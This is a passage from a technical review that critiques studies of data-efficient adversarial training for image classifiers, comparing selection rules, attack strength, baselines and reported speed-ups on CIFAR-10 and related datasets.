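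It is unclear whether difficult images are the right ones to attack. An experiment in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* first trained on the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 random ones. After the learning rate dropped, separate runs continued on all 20,000 images, only the random ones, or only the hard ones. Test robustness fell in both runs that kept the hard images and rose in the run without them. This is stronger evidence against the loss rule than against the margin rule, because a badly misclassified image has a high loss but is unlikely to be selected by margin.

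### The CIFAR-10 scores

Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. The selective methods attacked 25 per cent of each batch.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-40 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 89.27 | 11.55 |
| Random quarter attacked | 71.28 | 30.23 |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 73.48 | 32.19 |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 79.32 | 40.25 |
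| All images attacked | 78.73 | 38.02 |

At face value, the margin rule gains ten points over random selection and makes three quarters of the attacks unnecessary. Gradient matching gains only two points and trails full training by almost six. The abstract nevertheless describes the proposed methods together as comparable to full training or better. The differences are smaller on handwritten digits, where the margin rule scores 91.25 per cent, full training 91.14, gradient matching 90.77 and random selection 88.98.

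The paper lists PGD-20 and AutoAttack as its evaluation attacks, but its tables contain only PGD-40 results. PGD-40 is no weaker than PGD-20, but AutoAttack would have been the better test. The paper also gives one score per method, with no measure of variation between runs. In the later rerun by Asante and colleagues, margin selection's score varied by 0.8 to 1.0 points between runs, so a 2.2-point lead from a single comparison is weak evidence.

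### What an undefended network should score

The network trained on clean images can be used to check the attack. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has an adversarial example within 8/255 of almost every test image, so its true robust accuracy is close to zero. Any measured accuracy above that is the share of images for which the attack failed to find an adversarial example that exists.

*SORA* reports this check for the same architecture. A single FGSM step left an undefended ResNet-18 with 8.65 per cent accuracy, while PGD-10 and AutoAttack each left it with 0.00 per cent. Asante and colleagues also measured 0.00 per cent, using PGD-50 on a slightly different network. These results make the 11.55 per cent in the table above suspicious, since forty steps of PGD left higher accuracy there than one step of FGSM did in *SORA*.

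An error in the pixel scale could explain it. Programs often divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about a quarter of the full range on CIFAR-10. If the attack then applies a limit of 8/255 to the rescaled values, the limit on the original pixel values is only about 2/255. A very small step size or an error elsewhere in the evaluation code could also weaken the attack. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

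A weak attack inflates the scores of all the networks, but not necessarily by the same amount. A network that trains on many clean images may be closer to an ordinary classifier than one trained entirely on attacked images. An attack that fails on ordinary classifiers might therefore also fail more often on the first network, which would bias the comparison in favour of selective training.

The check can expose a weak attack but can't prove that an attack is strong. GAIRAT's networks withstood cross-entropy PGD because of how their logits were arranged, even though the same attack would have reduced an undefended network's accuracy to zero.

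### A fully trained network that scores too low

Ye and colleagues report that full training scored 38.02 per cent under PGD-40, which is unusually low, whereas if the attack was too weak, the score should have been unusually high. In *SORA*, a fully trained ResNet-18 scored 50.99 per cent under PGD-10 and 46.46 per cent under AutoAttack. In *FastAT Benchmark*, a fully trained ResNet-18 scored 46.31 per cent under PGD-50 and 44.33 per cent under AutoAttack. The 38.02 per cent is more than six points below both AutoAttack scores, and a properly working attack would probably have lowered it further.

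At 40.25 per cent, the margin rule did better than the weakest of the three fully trained networks but worse than the other two.

Robust overfitting is one possible cause of the weak baseline. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, trained a PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, on all of CIFAR-10. The network scored 48.21 per cent under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint but 42.46 per cent at its last. Ye and colleagues do not report how many epochs they trained for or which checkpoint they tested. If they used the last checkpoint of a long run, full training may have lost more robustness to overfitting than selective training did, as probably happened in the ResNet-18 coreset comparison.

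The random-subset network trained on every clean image, yet its clean accuracy was 7.5 points lower than that of full training. In the coreset experiment, adding unattacked images raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. Here both fell, which suggests that the random-subset run went badly. If so, the margin rule's ten-point lead over it is also too large.

### How much time the method saved

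The paper states the reduction in adversarial computation in three ways: up to 50 per cent in the abstract, up to a factor of three in the list of contributions, and, in the section on computation, a factor of $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of each batch attacked. With $\rho=0.25$, the last factor is four.

Counting forward and backward passes supports a nearly threefold reduction in computation. With ten attack steps, full training needs 11 forward-backward pairs per image. Attacking a quarter of the images takes an average of 2.5 pairs per image, and the weight update takes another 1.25 (0.25 for the attacked versions and 1 for the clean ones). The total is 3.75 pairs, 2.9 times fewer than full training, if the program reuses the clean forward pass to compute the margins.

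On CIFAR-10, full training took 255.62 minutes and selective training took 198.53. Ye and colleagues call this nearly a twofold reduction, but full training took only 1.29 times as long. They don't say which selection rule they timed. Gradient matching would be slow in a straightforward implementation, because it needs a separate gradient for each image over millions of weights. If they timed the margin rule, a gap this large between the estimate and the measurement would point to inefficient code, and a better implementation might save much more time.

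### Selecting by local stability

Asante and colleagues argue that loss, margin and gradient describe the network only at the image itself, when what matters is how it behaves nearby. Their method, AGAT (augmentation-guided adversarial training), makes one altered copy $T(x)$ of each image and measures how much the logits $f$ change:

$$s(x)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(T(x))\|_2}{\|x-T(x)\|_2+\eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant. They call this score augmentation-based local stability, although a high score means that the network is unstable. AGAT attacks the 20 or 30 per cent of each batch with the highest scores and trains on the rest clean.

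Li and Spratling designed the alterations to reduce robust overfitting. The alterations may flip the image horizontally, crop it and move the remaining piece elsewhere on a black background, change its colours or shape, or erase a patch. Each kind of change has its own probability. A flipped or cropped picture of a dog still shows a dog, so the label should stay the same.

The score measures the size of a logit change but ignores its direction. Suppose a two-class network gives an image the logits 5 and 0. An altered copy with logits 2 and 3 flips the prediction, while one with logits 8 and −3 makes the network more confident in its original prediction. Both logit changes have a length of about 4.2, so the score is the same if the pixels changed by the same amount.

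The score also depends on which alteration the program randomly draws. In an invented example, a mild colour change moves an image by a distance of 1 and its logits by 0.5, for a score of 0.5. A flip moves the same image by 15 and its logits by 3, so it scores only 0.2 despite changing the logits six times as much. This randomness may help, because it spreads the attacks over more images as training goes on.

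### What the two theorems cover

AGAT's theory uses the local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which the logits change anywhere within a distance $r$ of the image:

$$L_x(r)=\sup_{x_1\ne x_2\in B_r(x)}\frac{\|f(x_1)-f(x_2)\|}{\|x_1-x_2\|}.$$

Asante and colleagues prove that neither a large margin nor a small loss at a point limits this rate. For any positive $\tau$, $\kappa$ and $C$, there is a classifier and an image with a margin above $\tau$, a cross-entropy loss below $\kappa$ and a local Lipschitz constant above $C$. The proof uses the linear classifier from the background section, with margin $A$ at the image and slope $n$ in one direction. Its loss at the image is $\log(1+e^{-A})$ and its Lipschitz constant is $n$. $A$ and $n$ can be chosen independently, so all three conditions can hold at once.

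A steep slope doesn't make an image vulnerable by itself, though, because vulnerability also depends on the margin. With a margin of $A=1{,}000$ and a slope of $n=100$, an attacker would have to move the image by $A/n=10$ to flip the label, but on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 allows a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. AutoAttack's FAB uses both the margin and the slope, whereas AGAT's score leaves out the margin.

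The other theorem is that if $T(x)$ lies within distance $\varepsilon$ of the image, then $s(x)\le L_x(\varepsilon)$. This follows almost directly from the definition, because $L_x$ is a maximum over pairs that include $(x, T(x))$. A high score therefore proves that the network is at least that unstable near the image.

AGAT leaves images with low scores unattacked, so it needs the opposite guarantee. A low score means only that one random alteration had little effect. In the linear classifier above, an alteration at right angles to the steep direction gives a score of zero however large $n$ is. Asante and colleagues' objection to margins applies equally to their own score.

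Flips and crops also rarely stay within the distance that the theorem assumes. If a pixel has brightness 200 and its mirror image has brightness 120, a horizontal flip changes both by 80 levels, ten times the budget of 8. Moving a cropped piece onto a black background can change a pixel's brightness from 100 to 0. Alterations can also be too large in Euclidean distance. Erasing an 8×8 patch of mid-grey pixels to black moves the image by about 6.9, four times the 1.74 that the attacker can reach. The theorem still holds for a ball large enough to contain the altered copy, but the instability may then lie outside the attacker's budget. Very mild colour changes might stay within the budget, but the method doesn't use only these.

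The score may still work as a rule of thumb, since a network that reacts strongly to a flip or a crop of an image might also be easy to attack on that image. Support for AGAT would then have to come from its experiments.

### The rerun of margin selection and AGAT's own scores

Asante and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST and PreActResNet-18 networks on the other datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of images. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD-50, averaged over three runs, with a selection share of 20 per cent. "Loss" is the rule of Mendonça and colleagues. The last column gives the AutoAttack accuracy that *SORA* (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and *FastAT Benchmark* (Tiny-ImageNet) report for fully trained PreActResNet-18 networks.

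| Dataset | Full | Random | Loss | Margin | AGAT | Full elsewhere, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86 | 91.82 | 89.19 | 91.60 | 93.52 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09 | 31.95 | 29.52 | 31.92 | 38.49 | 46.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.21 | 10.22 | 13.21 | 12.83 | 18.27 | 22.88 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.81 | 8.79 | 7.72 | 5.85 | 12.90 | 17.04 |

On CIFAR-10, margin selection scored 31.92 per cent when 20 per cent of each batch was attacked and 31.46 per cent when 30 per cent was. Both scores are more than four points below full training and nearly equal to random selection, so they do not reproduce the ten-point gain over random selection that Ye and colleagues reported on CIFAR-10. Margin selection did worse than random selection on Tiny-ImageNet and had a clear advantage only on CIFAR-100.

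The rerun isn't an exact replication. It used a different network and comes from a paper promoting a competing method. That paper describes the margin rule as a ranking of images, while the original selects them by weighted random sampling. The rerun may also have used AGAT's loss function, which divides the sum over all images by the batch size. With a clean-loss weight of 1 and 20 per cent of images attacked, the attacked images would then make up a fifth of the training objective instead of half, which could lower robustness on its own.

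AGAT beats full training on the three harder datasets, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and about four on the other two. But its CIFAR-10 score under PGD-50 is 7.7 points below the score for full training in *SORA* under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. The gaps on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are 4.6 and 4.1 points.

These networks were probably undertrained. With clean training alone, the CIFAR-10 network reached 83.46 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 92.94 per cent for the same architecture in *SORA*. The analysis of AGAT's scores uses snapshots from epochs 8, 12 and 16, which also suggests a short run. AGAT may therefore learn faster than full training without ending up more robust. Clean images could explain a fast start, but random selection uses just as many and scored 6.5 points lower on CIFAR-10, so something about AGAT's procedure made a difference under this attack.

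Gradient masking is another possibility that the evaluation couldn't have ruled out. On every dataset, the evaluation used the same budget and step size as training and mainly increased the number of steps. More steps would not have revealed GAIRAT's weakness. Li and Spratling give a similar warning about data augmentation. Another group had reported that training on images altered by AutoAugment, an automatically designed set of transformations, greatly increased robustness. Most of that gain came from testing with PGD. Under AutoAttack, such a network scored 48.71 per cent, only half a point above an ordinary one. AGAT uses its altered images only for scoring, so it may not have the same problem.

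The random-selection results may be a sign of masking. On all four datasets, attacking 20 per cent of each batch gave a higher score than attacking 30 per cent (10.22 against 8.73 per cent on CIFAR-100). The differences are small and could be due to chance. Attacking fewer images should not make a network more robust, but it might raise the score because training on more clean images tends to increase the logits, which can weaken a cross-entropy attack.

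### Training times in the rerun

Margin selection was the rule that took more than five times as long as full training in the CIFAR-10 timings by Asante and colleagues, described in the background section. Computing a margin takes at most one extra forward pass, so the rule itself can't explain the slowdown. The attacks weren't the cause either, because the time didn't fall when the share of each batch attacked dropped from 30 to 20 per cent. The figure reflects one implementation, and Ye and colleagues found their own version faster than full training.

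AGAT cut training time by only 14 per cent on CIFAR-10 but by 56 per cent on CIFAR-100, where it took 16.0 minutes and full training took 36.6. The two datasets have the same number and size of images, and the networks trained on them are almost identical. Each selective method took nearly the same time on both datasets, but full training took twice as long on CIFAR-100. If full training ran for more epochs on CIFAR-100, the larger saving comes from an unequal comparison.

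AGAT's time barely depends on the number of attacks either. Reducing the share of each batch attacked from 30 to 20 per cent should remove about a fifth of the passes, but it cut the CIFAR-10 time by only 1 per cent. Preparing the altered images probably takes much of the time. Random selection needs no altered images and should be faster still, but the runtime comparison omits it.

A method that needs less computation may also make selection unnecessary. N-FGSM, a single-step method that starts from larger random noise, attacks every image using two pairs of forward and backward passes. AGAT needs about three pairs, plus two forward passes for scoring. *SORA* reports that a PreActResNet-18 trained with N-FGSM scored 43.95 per cent under AutoAttack, 5.5 points more than AGAT scored under PGD-50. The training lengths probably differ, so a fair test would give both methods the same computing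 time.

### Tests that would settle the claims

Ye and colleagues released their code, so anyone can start by attacking their undefended network again. If a corrected attack reduces its accuracy to zero, running the same attack on the other four networks would show whether the margin rule still performs best. The next test should be AutoAttack, with a separate score for each of its components. Neither paper tried PGD on rescaled logits, the attack that revealed GAIRAT's weakness. Adding it would take little computation.

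A fair comparison also requires training the full-data baseline for long enough and choosing its checkpoint on held-out images. For these architectures, the baseline should then reach about 46 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. If selective training comes within a percentage point of that over several runs, the claim of comparable robustness would be well supported. If full training improves with a longer schedule and selective training doesn't, selective training's published leads came from the schedule.

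A simple control would isolate the effect of AGAT's selection rule: compute the scores as usual, but shuffle them within each batch before choosing which images to attack. Everything else, including the extra forward passes, would stay the same. If robust accuracy under AutoAttack then fell by several points, the scores would contain useful information.

It would also help to attack the training images and compare accuracy on those the rule selected often with accuracy on those it seldom selected. A large gap would show that robustness doesn't carry over fully from attacked images to the others. But the rule selects images because they look fragile, so the comparison also needs the accuracy of a network trained with every image attacked, measured on the same two groups.

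## Subset training scored with AutoAttack, and the random-subset baseline

Ye et al. and Asante et al. attacked only part of each batch, but neither reported AutoAttack scores. *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing All Examples* (Losch, Omran et al., 2024) tested a similar idea with AutoAttack. Attacking half of CIFAR-10 preserved about 96 per cent of the robustness of full training, and a random half worked about as well as the hardest half. Studies that dropped images altogether usually lost more robustness, and some of their selection rules did worse than random choice.

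### Deciding in advance which images to attack

When a method selects images afresh in each batch, an image it leaves clean in one epoch may be attacked in the next. Losch and colleagues ruled this out by splitting the training set into two parts, $A$ and $B$, before training began. The network trained on both, but only images in $A$ were ever attacked:

$$\min_\theta\Big[w_A\sum_{i\in A}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i)+w_B\sum_{i\in B}L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

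Both weights were 1 in the main experiments. Any robustness on images like those in $B$ therefore had to carry over from $A$.

After each cut in the learning rate, they ran AutoAttack on a tenth of the validation images. They kept the checkpoint that did best and reported its AutoAttack accuracy on the other nine tenths. Selecting checkpoints this way protects the full-data baseline from robust overfitting.

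Most of the experiments limit the perturbation's Euclidean length ($\ell_2$) to 0.5. In one series on CIFAR-10, $A$ contained a single class. Attacking only cats during training gave 37.8 per cent robust accuracy on the other nine classes, and attacking only cars gave 17.1 per cent. Without adversarial training, the figure is close to zero. Full adversarial training averages about 72 per cent on the classes other than cats and 67 per cent on those other than cars, so training on attacked cats alone gave the other classes about half the robust accuracy of full training, and training on attacked cars alone gave about a quarter.

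In general, attacking classes that are hard for an ordinary network to classify made other classes more robust than attacking easy ones did. Similar classes did not help each other most, since trucks reached 53 per cent when only cats were attacked but 35 per cent when only cars were.

The attacked class became more robust than under full training, at 50 per cent compared with 41 for cats and 94 compared with 85 for cars. This may be because every attacked image in such a run has the same label, so the network can learn to treat traces of an attack as evidence for that class. If so, an attacker could also more easily make the network misclassify other images as cats or cars. Counting how often attacked test images received each wrong label would show whether this happened.

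### Attacking half of the images

Losch and colleagues also split the data by individual image. To rank images by difficulty, they trained an ordinary network and averaged the entropy of its predictions for each image over the epochs. Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads its probability evenly over all classes. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results when $A$ contained the hardest images.

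| Share attacked | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack accuracy, $\ell_2$ (%) | 52.1 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 68.7 | 69.0 |
| Clean accuracy (%) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 89.2 |

Attacking half of the images lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points. With seven attack steps, it takes an average of 4.5 pairs of forward and backward passes per image instead of eight, which is 56 per cent of the computation needed to attack every image. Training the ranking network for the same number of epochs would add another 12.5 per cent of the full amount.

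The ranking may not be worth that computation. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, random images gave about the same robustness as the hardest ones, even in small subsets. The easiest images gave clearly less. Losch and colleagues conclude that closeness to the decision boundary probably matters less than variety in the attacked images.

The choice of difficulty score made little difference either. With a tenth of CIFAR-100 attacked, entropy gave 21.0 per cent and the signed variance that Bullet-Train uses gave 22.3. With half attacked, they gave 38.0 and 38.1 per cent. The ten-point lead over random selection that Ye and colleagues reported for their margin rule therefore looks even less likely, although their rule follows the network's current margins, which a fixed ranking can't do.

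### A collapse despite a ten-step attack

An appendix repeats the image experiments with the $\ell_\infty$ norm at 8/255. The overall pattern was the same, except that robust accuracy fell to 0 per cent on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 when only the hardest tenth of the images were attacked. It did not collapse when the attacked tenth was random or consisted of the easiest images.

Losch and colleagues compare this to the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training. They had already switched to ten attack steps of 1/255 to prevent it, which helped but didn't solve the problem. A multi-step training attack can therefore fail to prevent collapse when a method attacks only the few hardest images. Any rule that concentrates attacks on difficult images needs testing at its smallest subset size, in the norm for which robustness is claimed.

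### What a random subset measures

Suppose a network trained on selected data is less robust than one trained on all the data. The loss could come from having fewer images, or from having the wrong ones. A random subset of the same size separates the two. If $F$, $D$ and $R$ are the robust accuracies of the networks trained on the full data, the selected subset and the random subset, then

$$F-D=(F-R)-(D-R).$$

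The first bracket is the cost of having less data, and the second is what the selection rule adds.

Nieth and colleagues provide all three numbers in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*. They pruned CIFAR-10 by removing the images with the lowest "dynamic uncertainty", which is the standard deviation of the network's probability for the true class within each ten-epoch window, averaged over all windows. An image whose probability stays at 0.9 scores zero. If the probability is 0.4 for five epochs of a window and 0.8 for the other five, the image scores 0.21 for that window.

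They computed the score either from ordinary training or from the attacked images in adversarial training. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent, for a WideResNet-28-10 trained with TRADES. The budget is 128/255 for $\ell_2$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$.

| Data removed | Selection | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.97 | 54.19 |
| 25% | Uncertainty, ordinary training | 71.50 | 50.22 |
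| 25% | Uncertainty, attacked images | 72.81 | 52.58 |
| 25% | Random | 67.20 | 47.58 |
| 50% | Uncertainty, ordinary training | 62.93 | 39.47 |
| 50% | Uncertainty, attacked images | 66.93 | 41.04 |
| 50% | Random | 64.21 | 44.93 |

With a quarter of the data removed, the better selection rule lost only 1.6 points against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 5.0 fewer than the 6.6 lost with a random subset. With half removed, the rule lost 13.2 points, 3.9 more than the random subset's 9.3. Without the random baseline, the whole 13.2-point loss would seem to come from using less data.

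The problem would not have been visible from clean accuracy alone. At half the data, the $\ell_\infty$ network trained on the rule's selection was less robust than the one trained on random images but had higher clean accuracy, 80.19 per cent against 77.38.

The random baseline may be too weak. Removing a quarter of the data should make training about 1.33 times as fast, but the reported speed-up for the random $\ell_\infty$ run is 2.83. Either that run used faster hardware or it trained for less time than the others. If it trained for less time, the rule's true lead is smaller than the reported five points. At half the data, the random run was 2.96 times as fast instead of the expected two. If shorter training explains that too, the rule's true deficit there would be larger than the reported 3.9 points. The paper also reports a single score for each setting, without the spread between runs.

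The published speed-ups leave out the time spent computing the scores, which requires adversarial training on the full dataset. At the reported speed-up of 1.55, scoring the images and then training one $\ell_\infty$ network on three quarters of them takes about 1.65 times as long as full training. The method would save time only if at least three networks used the same scores.

### Comparing ℓ2 and ℓ∞

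At half the data, the better uncertainty rule beats random selection by 2.7 points in $\ell_2$ but loses to it by 3.9 points in $\ell_\infty$, so success in one norm doesn't show that a rule will succeed in the other.

The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ budgets each allow some changes that the other doesn't. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If an attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 128/255 changes them all equally, each can move by only about 2.3/255, compared with 8/255 under the $\ell_\infty$ budget. But the $\ell_2$ attacker can also use the whole budget on one value and move it by 128/255, which the $\ell_\infty$ attacker can't do. In practice, the $\ell_\infty$ budget is harder to defend against, as the 19-point gap between the fully trained networks suggests.

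Pruning also reduced robust accuracy proportionally more in $\ell_\infty$ than in $\ell_2$. Random halving removed 12 per cent of the full network's robust accuracy in $\ell_2$ and 17 per cent in $\ell_\infty$, while the better uncertainty rule removed 8 and 24 per cent. Losch and colleagues found the collapse in $\ell_\infty$ as well, but most of their detailed results are in $\ell_2$, so those results are weaker support for the $\ell_\infty$ claims made for most data-efficient methods.

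The norm may also affect whether unattacked images are useful. At nearly the same $\ell_2$ budget, leaving half of the images unattacked lowered robust accuracy by 2.7 points in the experiments of Losch and colleagues, while dropping a random half lowered it by 8.8 points in those of Nieth and colleagues. This suggests that keeping the unattacked images helps, though the networks and objectives differ. In $\ell_\infty$, Dolatabadi and colleagues found that adding the unattacked half to a coreset instead lowered robust accuracy by about five points. Their loss gave attacked images a different weight, so the norm is only one possible reason for the disagreement.

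### Pruning by loss

*Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* uses many more runs and shows that a selection rule can do worse than random selection. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 30 networks for each setting and scored them with AutoAttack after training. They used FGSM with a random start and removed data once, early in training. Their loss-based rule removes equal numbers of the lowest-loss (easiest) and highest-loss (hardest) images.

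| CIFAR-10 images removed | Random, AutoAttack (%) | Loss-based, AutoAttack (%) | Random, minutes | Loss-based, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.59 | 44.59 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| 20% | 39.63 | 37.84 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| 60% | 33.54 | 25.32 | 16.0 | 16.6 |

The rule scored 1.8 points below random selection with 20 per cent of the data removed and 8.2 points below with 60 per cent removed. The standard deviation between runs was at most 1.4 points, so with 30 runs per setting neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The rule was also slightly slower.

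On MNIST, robust accuracy was about the same after loss-based pruning removed 60 per cent of the images. It was 70.11 per cent with pruning (standard deviation 7.8 points) and 70.05 per cent with full training (7.3 points). Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as an increase, but with standard deviations that large, a difference of 0.06 points is no evidence of improvement.

To find out what went wrong on CIFAR-10, they removed low-loss and high-loss images separately. Removing low-loss images badly damaged both clean and robust accuracy. Removing high-loss images mainly lowered clean accuracy, and robust accuracy was only slightly worse than with random removal. Training still depended on the low-loss images, even though the network already classified them confidently.

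Kaufmann and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each image has one robust feature, which an attacker can't change, and many fragile ones. Suppose the robust feature matches the label in 95 per cent of one half of the data and 70 per cent of the other, or 82.5 per cent overall. A robust classifier relies on this feature, so its low-loss images are those where the feature matches the label. Removing half of these low-loss images lowers the overall match rate to about 70 per cent, which makes the robust feature less useful to learn. Removing the high-loss images instead raises the rate to 100 per cent. Real images have no single robust feature, but the model shows how removing low-loss images could harm robustness in particular.

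### Why rules fail when they remove a lot

A random subset of any size has roughly the same mix of images as the full dataset, but a selection rule changes the mix, and the change grows as the subset shrinks. Suppose 30 per cent of the images are hard and a rule keeps the hardest ones. Hard images then make up 40 per cent of the subset if the rule keeps three quarters of the data, 60 per cent if it keeps half, and 100 per cent if it keeps 30 per cent. The test set still has 30 per cent hard images, so the smaller the subset, the less the network's training data resembles the test data.

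This fits both the uncertainty rule, which removes images with stable predictions, and loss-based pruning, which removes many of the easiest images. Light pruning may mostly remove redundant images. Once those are gone, the same rule starts to remove images needed for training.

If so, keeping easy images should work better in small subsets, and *The Easy Path to Robustness* reports that it does. Its method, EasyCore, ranks images by the average size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels during ordinary training, and keeps those with the smallest averages. With TRADES on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, EasyCore beat a random subset by 4.6 points when each kept 5 per cent of the data, and by 1.7 points when each kept 60 per cent. The paper tested both with PGD-20. It abbreviates adversarial accuracy as "AA", which other papers use for AutoAttack, so a reader could easily mistake these for AutoAttack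 scores.

EasyCore's success is compatible with the finding of Losch and colleagues that hard images are better to attack than easy ones. In their experiments, the network still trained on clean versions of the easy images. EasyCore discards the images it doesn't select, so the network has to learn from the subset alone both what the classes look like and how to resist attacks.

The EasyCore experiments also provide a random-subset baseline for the CRAIG coresets of Dolatabadi and colleagues, though they omit the warm start on all the data. The table gives PGD-20 accuracy in per cent.

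| Dataset and share kept | Random | CRAIG, chosen once | CRAIG, reselected | EasyCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 36.27 | 36.05 | 40.26 | 38.71 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 46.27 | 44.27 | 45.98 | 48.01 |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 14.05 | 10.27 | 12.66 | 19.90 |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 22.40 | 15.52 | 17.51 | 25.53 |

CRAIG beat random selection in only one of these four settings, and only when it reselected the images every 20 epochs. Selecting once with CRAIG did worse than random selection in all four. With 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, though, both versions of CRAIG beat random selection, scoring 26.18 and 30.74 per cent against 23.83. The random baseline is needed to judge how much of the coresets' robustness came from gradient matching.

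Shinde and Madabhushi (2025), in *Data-Efficient and Robust Coreset Selection via Sparse Adversarial Perturbations*, likewise find that the best images to keep depend on the subset's size. They use FGSM, a single-step attack, on a few pixels to rank CIFAR-10 images by how sensitive the network is to changes in them. Keeping the least sensitive images works better in very small subsets, while keeping the most sensitive works better above 20 to 30 per cent of the data. With 1 or 10 per cent of the data, their methods beat selection based on DeepFool, another attack, by up to 15.1 per cent. At moderate sizes they only match the best standard methods, which include random selection. The abstract names no attack used to test the trained networks, so these gains are not evidence of robustness to strong attacks.

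### Selecting from two million synthetic images

Researchers now often add millions of generated images to adversarial training, which makes pruning more attractive but scoring every image less practical. Nieth and colleagues therefore computed uncertainty scores for a smaller set and estimated the rest by giving each image the average score of its nearest neighbours, as measured by a network that places similar images close together. They then selected one million of two million synthetic CIFAR-10 images.

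In $\ell_\infty$, selection by estimated scores gave 62.29 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, and random selection gave 63.13. Requiring equal numbers from each class raised the score-based result to 63.56. This was 0.43 points, or 43 test images, above random selection, but clean accuracy was 0.36 points lower. A difference this small could be due to chance, or to a slightly different balance between clean and robust accuracy. In $\ell_2$, class-balanced selection by score gave 81.28 per cent, 0.49 points above the 80.79 for random selection.

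Class balance mattered more than the scores. Balancing the classes added 1.27 points in $\ell_\infty$, probably because averaging scores over neighbours blurs differences between individual images but preserves differences between classes. Pruning by these averaged scores would then remove too many images from the easy classes. Random selection keeps the classes nearly balanced without a separate balancing step.

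A smaller experiment separates the effect of the uncertainty rule from the effect of errors in its estimated scores. On 50,000 synthetic images, full training reached 53.32 per cent in $\ell_\infty$. With half the images removed, selecting by the true scores gave 48.52 per cent, random selection 45.37 and the estimated scores 42.11. The rule can beat random selection at half the data, although it failed to do so on the original CIFAR-10 images. Computing the true scores still requires training on all the images first.

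### Coresets that clearly beat random selection

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, report a much larger advantage over random selection. They pre-trained networks without labels using contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to other images. The adversarial version also attacks the copies. They then trained a linear classifier on the fixed features using labelled images and tested it with AutoAttack.

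Their rule first measures how much an attack changes the network's output on held-out images. It then selects the batches whose training gradients should reduce this change the most, and reselects every 20 epochs. The rule is similar to Adv-GLISTER's but needs no labels. On CIFAR-10, pre-training on all the data gave 39.19 per cent.

| Share of data | Coreset, AutoAttack (%) | Random, AutoAttack (%) |
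|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32.49 | 22.96 |
| 10% | 34.30 | 27.19 |
| 20% | 37.21 | 29.87 |

These are medians of three runs, and the gaps of 7 to 10 points are far too large to be sampling error. Giving random selection more time didn't close the gap. With 20 per cent of the data and a longer initial phase on the full dataset, random selection reached 31.62 per cent in 18.7 hours, while the coreset reached 37.21 per cent in 13.0 hours.

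The coreset's advantage over random selection shrinks when adversarial training follows the pre-training. In one experiment, Xu and colleagues pre-trained on 5 per cent of ImageNet and then adversarially trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. Final robustness was 52.21 per cent with the coreset and 50.12 per cent with random selection. Pre-training without attacks still gave 49.71 per cent, so most of the robustness came from the later training.

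They also applied their rule to ordinary adversarial training with labels. With 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, the coreset network scored 49.46 per cent under PGD-20, compared with 32.66 for random selection and 52.11 for full training. But all the subset runs began with 30 epochs on the full dataset, followed by 90 on the subset. That is equivalent to 34.5 full epochs of training, and 87 per cent of it used all the data. A full-data run stopped after about 35 epochs, with its learning rate lowered, would show how much the coreset contributed.

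The random baseline is surprisingly low for a network that started with 30 epochs on the full training set. Robust overfitting could explain this if the random 5 per cent stayed the same for the other 90 epochs. The published algorithm implies that the random subset was redrawn whenever the coreset was, but the implementation follows an outside software library and may not do this. A fair baseline has to use subsets of the same size as the coreset and redraw them as often.

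For single-step training, Xu and colleagues ran both PGD-20 and AutoAttack on networks trained with half of CIFAR-10, using the settings of Dolatabadi and colleagues. Full training scored 45.80 per cent under PGD-20 and 41.04 under AutoAttack. The gradient-matching coreset scored 45.71 and 40.92, and the coreset chosen by their own rule scored 45.89 and 41.06. All three scored about 4.8 points lower under AutoAttack, so training on half the data caused no extra loss in this comparison. Xu and colleagues didn't include a randomly chosen half, so the results don't show whether either selection rule was needed.

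## What the cases share, and how to check a new claim

The six cases had similar gaps in their evaluations, although five saved computation and GAIRAT only weighted the images unequally. Only the pruning study and the fixed-subset study used AutoAttack in their main comparisons. The figures in the table are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless noted.

| Case | What it saved | Training attack | Evaluation attack | What a stronger attack or fairer comparison changed, or left untested |
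|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step training (Wong and colleagues) | Attack steps | FGSM with a random start | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 46.1 to 43.2 per cent. Larger steps or budgets gave zero. PGD-7 with the same speed-ups was 4.6 points better. |
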